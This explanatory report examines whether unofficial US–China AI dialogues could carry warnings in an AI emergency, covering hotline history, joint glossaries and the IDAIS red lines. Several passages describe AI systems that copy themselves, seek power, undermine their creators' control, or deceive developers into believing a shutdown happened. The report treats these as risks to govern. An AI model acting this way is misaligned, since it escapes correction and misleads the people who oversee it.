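# Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI as channels in an AI emergency

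## What unofficial dialogues are and what an emergency would ask of them

Unofficial US–China dialogues on artificial intelligence (AI) are meetings at which scientists, scholars, former officials and security experts from the two countries discuss the dangers of AI without speaking for their governments. They began in 2019 and have become more frequent since 2023. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, cites a count of twelve such dialogues between China and the West. The two governments held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and none for the next two years. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an alert channel for AI incidents.

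Some experts hope that the unofficial meetings can do more than spread ideas. Participants who have spent days together know whom to call. If something went badly wrong with an AI system while the two governments were not talking, or were talking too slowly, participants might be able to pass a warning to each other.

### Three tracks

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track one talks are between serving officials who speak for their governments, and the Geneva meeting is the US–China example in AI. Track two talks are between people outside government. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes them as informal contact between private citizens and mentions the dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials join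 in. A Brookings–Tsinghua session would become track 1.5 if someone from the State Department or the Chinese Foreign Ministry took part.

A track-two participant can propose an idea that no ministry would yet endorse, explain how a technology or a government works, and report back to officials at home, but cannot commit a government to anything. In spring 2026, three American researchers went to China to argue that both countries should worry about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They went "not as government representatives" (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, *Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). At other unofficial meetings, participants have compared terminology, worked through case studies and simulated conflicts involving AI. In *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), China-US Focus expected such meetings to remain more productive than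 official talks on AI and military security.

Guest and Williams also point out that participants may reveal what their country's AI systems can do, or where those systems are weak. A rival who learns that the AI running some piece of infrastructure is fragile knows what to attack. This risk would be serious in an emergency, because a useful warning about a failing system would contain much the same information. The engineer best placed to give that warning may therefore have the strongest reason to withhold it.

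People with unofficial ties also seem to judge the two governments differently from people who have negotiated for one of them. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people active in track-two or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official AI talks. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials gave only two of them better than even odds of a productive dialogue. The track-two group was more hopeful about nearly all twelve. The direction of the gap is unsurprising, though the sample is very small and drawn mostly from one diplomat's own contacts.

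### What counts as an AI incident

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, has developed a definition of an AI incident for use between the two governments. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, defines it as a "discrete event" in which the "malfunction, compromise, misuse, or unexpected behavior" of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for "an urgent large-scale response". The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance declines over months, because these need steady repair rather than an urgent response.

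In the first of their three examples, an autonomous AI system malfunctions. In the second, thieves who work for no government steal the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), and copies spread around the world. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. In the third, a compromised AI system launches cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in several countries at once.

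An incident of this kind becomes an AI emergency when the US and Chinese governments need to reach each other within hours or days. For example, if officials in Beijing traced the cyberattack to an American model, they would have to decide whether it was an accident, a crime or an act of war without knowing what their counterparts in Washington knew.

### What a channel has to do

Elmgren and Koh fault the existing lines between the two capitals for their speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Scobell, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*, come at the problem from the study of diplomatic signals, and look at the message, the messenger, the means of sending it and the intended audience. Between them they suggest seven tests for any emergency channel, official or not:

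- Reach: the message gets to someone who can act on it.
- Authority: the sender speaks for a government, or the recipient can at least tell whether that is so.
- Credibility: the recipient has grounds to believe the message.
- Speed: it arrives, and an answer comes back, while there is still something to be done.
- Technical expertise: people at both ends can describe the fault and judge how serious it is.
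- Agreed procedures: both sides have settled beforehand who contacts whom, and in what form.
- Survival of a political quarrel: the channel still works when the governments are angry with each other.

How much each of these matters depends on the job. Alerting the other side that something has happened takes reach and speed but little authority, so a phone call from a well-connected professor might be enough. Explaining what the system did takes expertise. Vouching for a claim ("this was an accident, we did not send it") takes credibility and knowledge of whether the claim is true. Negotiating over who will shut down what takes authority, so people outside government cannot do it, but they might help with the other three jobs.

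### The hotline record before 2024

Unofficial ties attract interest because the official lines do not work well. The two governments have had a telephone link between their leaders since 1998. A decade later they added the Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries, announced on 29 February 2008 (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). Neither link connects the two sides instantly. To use the defence link, one government requests a call or video conference between named officials and waits for the other to respond.

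Elmgren and Koh report that the link requires 48 hours' notice. *'It just rang'* (Knickmeyer, 2023) describes the 48 hours as time for the other side to respond, and adds that nothing stops the officials from talking at once. The written rules ask for 48 hours' notice only in ordinary circumstances. In a crisis, either side can request a call without notice, and a reply is due within a day. That is a long time if a compromised AI system is attacking power stations. However, the notice rule cannot explain why calls went unanswered.

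Difficulty reaching Chinese leaders in a crisis predates the defence link. On 7 May 1999 US aircraft flying for NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for a week. In testimony to Congress that month, *The Effects on US-China Relations* (1999), Stanley Roth, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, complained of an "inexplicable delay". *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirms that the two men spoke on 14 May, at Clinton's request. The Chinese ambassador, Li Zhaoxing, had prepared for the call by visiting the White House the day before to say that Jiang was ready to talk, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis ‘Crucial Test’*.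 The delay is well documented, but Elmgren and Koh's claim that calls on the leaders' hotline itself went unanswered is harder to confirm, because Roth did not specify the line.

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. The US embassy in Beijing immediately asked for a meeting at the Foreign Ministry, but the ministry did not receive Ambassador Joseph Prueher until 7 p.m. Darryl Johnson, a senior State Department official who handled the affair, recalled in an oral history that it was a Sunday morning, the ministry apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre, and most of China's senior leaders were out of town planting trees (Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air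 Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries*, 2016). Johnson remembered the meeting as almost twelve hours after the collision. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) puts the collision at 9.07 a.m., about ten hours before the meeting.

Reaching the ministry did not solve much. Prueher, a former naval aviator, argued that a slow propeller plane could not have overtaken a jet, but his Chinese counterpart kept repeating the official version. The ministry promised American diplomats access to the crew, but officers on Hainan made them wait until late the following evening. The Chinese embassy in Washington knew less than the State Department did. When Jiang left for Latin America on 4 April, the process nearly stopped because he had not delegated it to anyone. So although the Americans had expertise, for days they had no Chinese counterpart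 who could act.

Personal acquaintance may eventually have helped. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, later wrote that she got Argentine officials to carry a telephone to her Chinese counterpart at a barbecue. *Why the US and China's relationship is vital*, in Geographical, presents that call as the moment that made a resolution possible. If the counterpart was travelling with Jiang, the call came days into the crisis, not on the first night. The Congressional Research Service instead saw an apparent turning point in a letter from Secretary of State Colin Powell to Vice Premier Qian Qichen, whom Powell had met in Washington less than two weeks earlier. Rice and Powell were both serving officials, so neither story is evidence for track two.

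It is also unclear whether anyone tried the presidential hotline in 2001, although it is well attested that American calls went unanswered. Elmgren and Koh count the hotline among the lines that the Chinese side did not answer. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer*, write that it was not used, but they agree that the Chinese side did not answer American calls for a day.

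When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China responded with large military exercises, cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate change. Politico reported that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and got no reply. That report relied on three unnamed people, according to the South China Morning Post article *China ‘justified’ in cancelling defence talks with US*. The direct lines still existed, even though Beijing had cancelled the meetings around them.

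Yet the two governments were in touch throughout. Scobell and colleagues, a joint American and Chinese team, interviewed more than a dozen policymakers and analysts in each country, and one American described private contacts in an "almost daily rhythm". But when President Joe Biden spoke to President Xi Jinping on 28 July, some of the Chinese interviewees took the call itself to mean that Pelosi would not go. On 4 August the United States postponed a missile test as a sign of restraint, and the Chinese interviewees did not see it as a message until much later.

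In the episode most relevant to unofficial channels, Hu Xijin, who held no government post but had edited the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, tweeted that the Chinese military had the right to "forcibly dispel" Pelosi's aircraft. American planners took precautions without knowing whether Hu was passing on official thinking or showing off, and interviewees in both countries still disagreed about it afterwards. If a Chinese scientist called an American colleague about a runaway AI system, the Americans would also not know whether the caller was passing on official thinking.

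On 4 February 2023 a US fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined. Both governments confirmed this publicly, so this case is not open to the same doubts. China's defence ministry said the Americans had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue (The Washington Times, 2023). So the request arrived, and someone in Beijing decided to refuse it. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, told Knickmeyer that Chinese staff would answer test calls and holiday greetings, but that for anything sensitive they promised to call back when their leaders were ready and then did not.

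### Why people look to unofficial ties

There are two common explanations for the silence, and unofficial ties would help more with one than with the other. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, report that Chinese leaders suspect hotlines of making American forces bolder, as a seatbelt might make a reckless driver bolder. On this view, refusing a call is a form of protest, and a conversation between two scientists might still go ahead because it concedes nothing. Morris and Marcrum stress that senior Chinese officers cannot speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until Communist Party leaders have approved what they will say. An unofficial call would not shorten that approval process. It could only make it start sooner, and only if the person who took the call could pass the news upward.

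One encouraging precedent dates from the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that President Donald Trump might attack China before the election. Milley telephoned his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October. Li took the call, and Milley assured him that no attack was coming. Milley called again in January, and later defended both calls as a way to avoid misunderstanding (Lemire and Burns, 2021, *Milley defends calls to Chinese as effort to avoid conflict*). Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to track-two contacts, who had passed the Chinese fears on to the US defence establishment. They name no person or meeting, and both once worked at the US Institute of Peace, whose closure they regret as a loss to such exchanges. Still, it is believable that people outside government passed on the warning and a serving general then gave the reassurance.

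China also had a reason to pick up the phone in 2020, because its leaders were afraid. In 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, they considered themselves the injured party. An AI emergency could resemble either situation. If criminals obtained stolen model weights, both governments would be frightened and might welcome a call. A cyberattack that seemed to come from an American model would be much more like the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, at least for the first few hours.

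## Former officials and security experts: talks on military AI since 2019

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue grew out of a session on the risks of AI at Tsinghua University's World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2019. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), whether the two institutions could hold regular talks on AI and national security. The first round followed in October. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave this account at Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), which included members of both teams.

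Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, name two founders of the dialogue, Fu and John Allen, the retired Marine general who then ran Brookings. Chris Meserole, who helped set it up on the American side, recalled that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race but hardly talking to each other about it. He hoped that rules on military AI might develop as rules on nuclear weapons had, starting between two rival powers and then spreading.

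Funding for the talks comes from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl write in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy for part of the Biden administration, later led the American team. The teams meet about twice a year in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

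Xiao and Zhu write that the teams kept up this pace even when relations between the two countries were at their worst, though Xiao admitted that new sanctions made the sessions harder. The defence ministries did not, since Beijing cancelled military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. However, a meeting scheduled months ahead is easier to maintain than a phone line that somebody has to answer at night.

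### How the two teams worked

For the first few years, the teams published nothing about their meetings. Meserole thought this privacy helped. He also credited the dinners and side conversations, which he called "incredibly powerful" for building trust. The teams had met in person before the pandemic, so they already knew each other when they had to move online.

Before the early rounds, each side also sent the other written memos. Meserole most valued those in which each team described how AI systems fail. If planners on either side believe the other side does not know about these failures and will rush unsafe systems into service, they have a reason to rush too. The memos made that belief harder to hold. They might also make a warning more credible, because someone who has read the other side's account of how a targeting system can go wrong has less reason to dismiss a reported malfunction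 as an excuse.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, wrote many of the scenarios that the teams discussed. The first scenarios were simple hypotheticals, such as the accidental use of an AI-enabled conventional weapon, though one of the earliest sets included nuclear use. She took care that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. When the teams later met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side in a game about an AI system's mistake during a conventional war. The two teams also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found the differences informative because each side's choices showed what it feared most.

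By April 2024 Hass and Kahl had listed several points of agreement. One was that armed forces should use AI-enabled weapons in line with international law, including the rules on distinguishing combatants from civilians and avoiding disproportionate harm. Others were that people should keep appropriate oversight or control of such weapons, and that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed this last principle in November 2024.

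These rules cover how a military should behave before a system goes wrong, but none covers what to do once it has. The teams did explore confidence-building measures, which are steps two rivals take to reassure each other. Xiao and Zhu call this work exploratory and say mistrust and military rivalry made its prospects uncertain.

The teams also differed over how capable AI would become. At the webinar Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in every area). Xiao replied that Chinese experts disagreed fiercely about this among themselves. The disagreement matters in an emergency because an expert who thinks today's systems are fundamentally limited may be slow to believe that one has escaped its operators' control.

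### Two glossaries, side by side

Early on, the teams noticed that they were using the same words for different things, so they set up a working group on terminology. The two sides choose terms together, and each team then compiles its own definitions, drawing on its government's publications where it can. They compare the results and publish them separately. Hass and Kahl stress that the teams did not try to settle on minimal definitions that both sides could accept.

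At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six terms, including autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. That August, Brookings published the American list, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and Tsinghua CISS published a Chinese one, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that at the twelfth round, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them. The Americans added nine entries in March 2025 and another in January 2026.

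Even the word "weapon" shows why the teams needed to explain their terms. The Chinese team defines weapons by what they do to an enemy and divides them into offensive and defensive ones. The American team borrows a Pentagon definition of a weapons system that includes the staff and services needed to run it. An American who reports a fault in a weapons system might therefore mean a fault in its crew's procedures, while a Chinese reader might think of a faulty missile.

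Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the working group, said that the point of the project was to understand "why we define things differently". The published lists were not meant to secure agreement on each definition, though some descriptions make the project sound more ambitious. Kahl spoke of a shared glossary, according to China Daily, and Xiao and Zhu wrote of consensus on 25 terms. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) correctly complains that the two sides still have no mutually agreed glossary. Some of the Chinese participants may have hoped for more than an understanding of differences. Xiao said that they were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five established nuclear powers published in 2022, after ten years of discussion.

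Side-by-side definitions could still save time in an emergency. An American participant might call a Chinese one to say that a laboratory has lost control of a system. The American glossary defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, and lists deception and self-replication among the possible causes. A listener who knows that definition can immediately ask whether the system has stopped following instructions or is copying itself onto other computers. Without it, the two could lose time discussing different events.

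Another American entry, on an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", comes close to describing an AI emergency. In such a crisis, either a technical failure sets off a chain reaction that governments cannot quickly stop, or governments can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate the conflict and whether the other side's actions were intentional.

The American list has gaps, though. It includes unmanned underwater vehicles and robot swarms but has no entry for AI incidents or model weights, so it would be little help with a theft from an AI company. Its definition of loss of control cites no government source, so an official in Washington might use the phrase differently. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), points out that no mechanism carries the definitions into the work of the US standards agency.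 The people most likely to know the glossary wrote it, and they may not be on duty when a warning comes in.

Qi Haotian of Peking University has proposed something better suited to the first hour. Writing in the June 2026 collection from CISS, Qi suggests that an official channel should leave blame aside and establish only whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". Each side would fill in a short template:

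- when the incident happened
- which sector it affects
- how confident the sender is about who or what caused it
- any signs that someone has faked the evidence
- what the sender has done to contain it

Two professors could use the same template over the phone, but they would probably get stuck at the third line, because confidence about the cause depends on technical logs and intelligence that governments and companies hold.

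### The pilot in Green-Land

A separate series of unofficial meetings dealt more directly with accidents. American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, the same week as the government talks in Geneva. Two American participants described the series in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior US official who asked for anonymity.

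DefenseScoop did not name the organisers. The most likely is INHR, a nonprofit that convenes experts on international security. The anonymous official said that AI came up in the series around 2018, and a flyer for INHR's 2025 United Nations event, *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE*, dates INHR's own multilateral dialogue to that year. The Americans went to Thailand hoping to finish a set of standards for testing military AI. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed such a document seven months later, and readers have to get the full text from INHR. These details strongly suggest INHR but do not confirm that it organised the talks.

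The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation, may have hosted the talks at an earlier stage. When Shanahan joined in about 2020, the participants were drafting a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Centre published a draft code for military AI after a two-year consultation with Chinese, American and other experts.

The anonymous official described one exercise from the series, a role-play between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. The country responsible says the strike was unintended and blames an algorithmic error. Asked to decide whether to believe this, the players concluded that nobody would if tensions were as high as those between the United States and China. The other government would assume that the attack was deliberate, and the country responsible could not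 prove otherwise unless it had worked on safety standards and openness about its systems long before.

In the exercise, the message arrives promptly but fails because the people who receive it have no grounds to believe it. A warning sent through a personal tie could face the same problem. A phone call from a trusted colleague might persuade the recipient that the caller is sincere, but the caller would only be repeating what the military had told them, and the military is the party under suspicion. An outsider could add to the military's account only if they knew independently how the weapon worked.

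The American official thought the exercise was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who until then had preferred to discuss broad principles. The article includes no Chinese participant's account of the exercise.

In a discussion of acceptable error rates, the official recalled, a Chinese participant said that a 75% safety level would do. The Americans asked whether a one-in-four risk of an accident was acceptable, and the Chinese participant asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The official said this might have been a joke. The official also called the speaker a Chinese official, which, if meant literally, would make the meeting track 1.5. Even after years of meetings, participants could still shock each other over how often a weapon may fail, and they would bring those different expectations to a call about a real failure.

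In Thailand, the Americans also wanted to settle how a country should investigate an accident involving its own military AI. Neither government would let in the other's investigators, and the anonymous official doubted that China would ever let in the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. The proposed standards therefore had to give outsiders reason to trust an investigation they could not join, and to trust that the system would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it.

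In December 2024, the experts published a more modest recommendation, that governments "consider establishing" standards for investigating serious incidents. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), an unsigned text with the same 22 recommendations, adds that such standards might settle how serious an incident must be to require an investigation, whether it stays within the country, who may see classified information, how to fix the fault and how much to disclose. These steps would all come in the weeks after an accident. The standards could help in the first hours only if both sides had adopted them in advance, because a government that had already promised an investigation could point to that commitment as well as giving its word.

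### From the meeting room to the ministry

Participants in both series tried to keep serving officials informed. Before the Thailand meeting, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. The anonymous official said that former officials can also go to their old colleagues and "debrief over a beer", and could only hope that the Chinese participants did the same. The official assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, but did not mind, because what the Americans said might reach Beijing faster if a Chinese intelligence officer wrote it up.

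The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has more regular routes to government on the Chinese side. Xiao and Zhu say the two think tanks invited official observers to their meetings and sent summary reports to government departments. CISS also does research for Chinese ministries, including the Foreign Ministry, so a CISS scholar with urgent news would know which office to call. But this work also makes CISS less independent of the government, so a call from CISS would raise the same doubt as Hu Xijin's tweet.

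These talks therefore do best on reach. They do less well on speed, since nobody in either series has described passing on anything urgent, and debriefings follow meetings held months apart. The American route also depends on who is in office. Kahl's former colleagues in the Pentagon's civilian leadership were Biden's political appointees and left when his administration did.

The participants' technical knowledge may be more limited. The Center for Data Innovation's *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (2024) notes that most participants in such talks are foreign-policy and military professionals, with few scientists or people from industry. Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, and Meserole, who now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, are exceptions. But if a commercial model started attacking power stations, most participants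 would have to ask an engineer what was happening before they could explain it to anyone in Beijing. The scientists who joined the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) from October 2023 know the technology better.

### Did the talks put AI on the summit agenda?

When Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The anonymous official told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven agreed results without the track two dialogues. In this account, the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders.

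That account of how an idea moves up a bureaucracy is believable, but it comes from someone who had spent years on these meetings, and DefenseScoop quotes no serving official who confirms it. AI could also have reached the summit agenda in other ways. ChatGPT had been public for a year, and two weeks earlier both governments had sent delegations to Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Hass and Kahl claim less, writing that their teams worked discreetly in part to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other on these questions. Forrest went further at the 2025 webinar and traced the leaders' later agreement on nuclear weapons to the publication of the glossary. But the teams had settled on that principle by April 2024, before the glossary came out in August.

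The talks probably made it easier for officials to agree in 2023, but it is much harder to show that AI would have been left out without them. Even if the official is entirely right, the idea took about five years to get from an unofficial meeting to the two presidents.

R. David Edelman, an American member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue who has also worked in government, is more cautious about what such talks can do. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast with Hass, he said that track two is a place to explore ideas, not policies, and that it can never claim better access than track one. Officials don't have time for a hundred hours of dialogue or a 50-page study on every question, so outsiders can do that work for them. Governments can then use the results or walk away, with "total deniability". That deniability makes the talks safe for governments in ordinary times, but in an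 emergency it would make it harder for anyone to vouch for a claim.

Edelman also said that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Meserole and Xiao spoke of trust among the experts in the room, while Edelman was talking about the two governments, which both fear that criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That shared fear would make either government more likely to take a warning about stolen model weights seriously. But to believe a claim that an American weapon had killed a Chinese pilot by mistake, Beijing would need the trust that Edelman says is missing.

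## AI scientists' meetings since October 2023

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, ran the event with the nonprofit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to the centre's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

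Some writers, including Nathan Gardels in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, place this meeting at Bletchley Park. The British government's AI safety summit opened there the day after the scientists published their statement.

Nineteen people signed the statement. They wanted governments to make developers register their most capable models, to monitor large data centres and to track AI incidents. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Their proposal most relevant to emergencies was that operators be required to shut down immediately any AI system that crossed a red line (a behaviour or capability that should not be allowed in any AI system), along with every copy of it. Governments would cooperate to preserve the ability to do this.

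That is feasible when all the copies run in one company's data centre. If thieves had spread stolen weights across several countries, officials would first have to find out from each other where the copies were running. The signatories did not explain how officials would do so.

### The Beijing red lines

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The Beijing Academy of AI hosted it with the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series and was founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' release, lists Bengio, Yao and a third Turing Award winner, Geoffrey Hinton, along with two governance scholars, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto. Fu Ying, who had co-founded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, also signed the statement.

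The Ditchley signatories had asked for red lines without drawing any. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the scientists proposed five:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system should not be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people have explicitly agreed and take part.
- Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
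- Weapons: no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

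In an emergency, these lines would give two scientists a shared shorthand, so a caller who said that a model was copying itself without approval would not have to explain why that was alarming. But most of the lines concern what a system can do, so a laboratory could discover in a routine test that its model had crossed one before anyone was in danger. And if criminals brought down a power grid by directing a model through every step of the attack, the cyberattack line might not have been crossed.

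Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" also leave a lot to judgement. The signatories knew this and asked for tests that would make the lines precise before any model came close to them.

On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers say the officials were enthusiastic but do not name them. The Financial Times took the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement, according to Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*. Their presence also made the meeting, at least for that day, closer to track 1.5 than to track two.

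Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, told Silicon UK there was "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. The choice of guests probably explains some of that agreement. Heide had helped write a guide for such meetings, IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, which recommends inviting people who are keen to work with others on AI safety. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of what either government thinks, or of how an official who had never attended would react to a call.

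### The Venice plan for emergencies

The scientists came closest to planning for an emergency at their third meeting, in Venice in September 2024. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Berggruen Institute, which also helps pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. All four founders came, and Hinton joined remotely. Other signatories included Fu, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

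In a New York Times report reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*, Hadfield asked "who are you going to call?" if researchers found that models were starting to improve themselves. There was no plan for that situation at the time.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that every state develop an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its own territory. These authorities would then meet in a new international body and write a global contingency plan for severe incidents. The signatories praised the AI safety institutes that several governments had recently set up, but did not say whether these should become the authorities.

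The authorities would commit to registering models, making certain disclosures and reporting incidents. According to the Times, the group wanted governments to be able to discuss risks without forcing companies to reveal their secrets to competitors. This would ease Guest and Williams's worry that a useful warning may also expose a weakness. However, the signatories did not settle what an incident report should contain or how soon it would be due. Qi Haotian's template, which came almost two years later, would fill part of that gap.

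The plan is vaguest about what would trigger it. The signatories wanted "tripwires" but did not define them. They did define early-warning thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model may be about to cross a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to make a rigorous case that the system was safe, and the state could require independent experts to approve that case before training or release continued.

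So if a model crossed an early-warning threshold, its developer and the developer's government would have to act, but nobody would yet have to alert the other government. That would require a further rule between the US and China, such as a duty to tell each other within a day if a model has copied itself outside its developer's control.

It was also unclear who would represent China. The United States already had an AI safety institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models with their developers. China had no obvious counterpart until February 2025, when a group of leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to years of work by Chinese scientists and policy advisers, some of whom had taken part in international discussions of AI risk.

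A Chinese official confirmed in July 2025 that the government had supported the association, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. But the association is a coalition of institutions, not a regulator. Its members would presumably have to ask a ministry or the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead AI regulator, to order a model shut down. An American warning sent to the association would then have to be passed on to one of these bodies.

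The Venice signatories also called for research into verification, or ways for one state to check another's claims about its AI systems without seeing everything inside them. Verification would address the problem in the Green-Land exercise, in which nobody believed that an algorithm had caused the fatal strike. If Beijing could check an American system's records, it would not have to take the Pentagon's word. But such methods need years of development, and both sides would have to install them before an accident happened.

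### Deception in Shanghai, cyberattacks in London

The Safe AI Forum held the fourth meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, in partnership with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Hinton, Yao, Russell, Hadfield, Fu and Xue attended, as did the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, believes this was Hinton's first trip to China. If so, he must have taken part in the 2024 Beijing meeting remotely.

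Earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger. In Shanghai the scientists wrote that some AI systems already had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for three things:

- developers should have to show that advanced models are safe, and keep monitoring them after release;
- the international community should agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with a body to coordinate standards;
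- researchers should work on systems that are safe by design.

Deception by an AI model would also complicate a warning. Suppose that engineers at a Chinese laboratory tell an American friend that they have shut down a model that was copying itself. If the model can mislead its developers, the engineers may be sincerely reporting a shutdown that never happened. The American has good reason to trust a friend's honesty, but that doesn't establish that the model was shut down. It would be useful to ask how the engineers know, and a scientist is more likely than a diplomat to ask and to understand the answer.

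The meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, apparently the most recent, concerned a more immediate threat. The Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted it, and all four founders took part. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) counts it as the fifth in the series.

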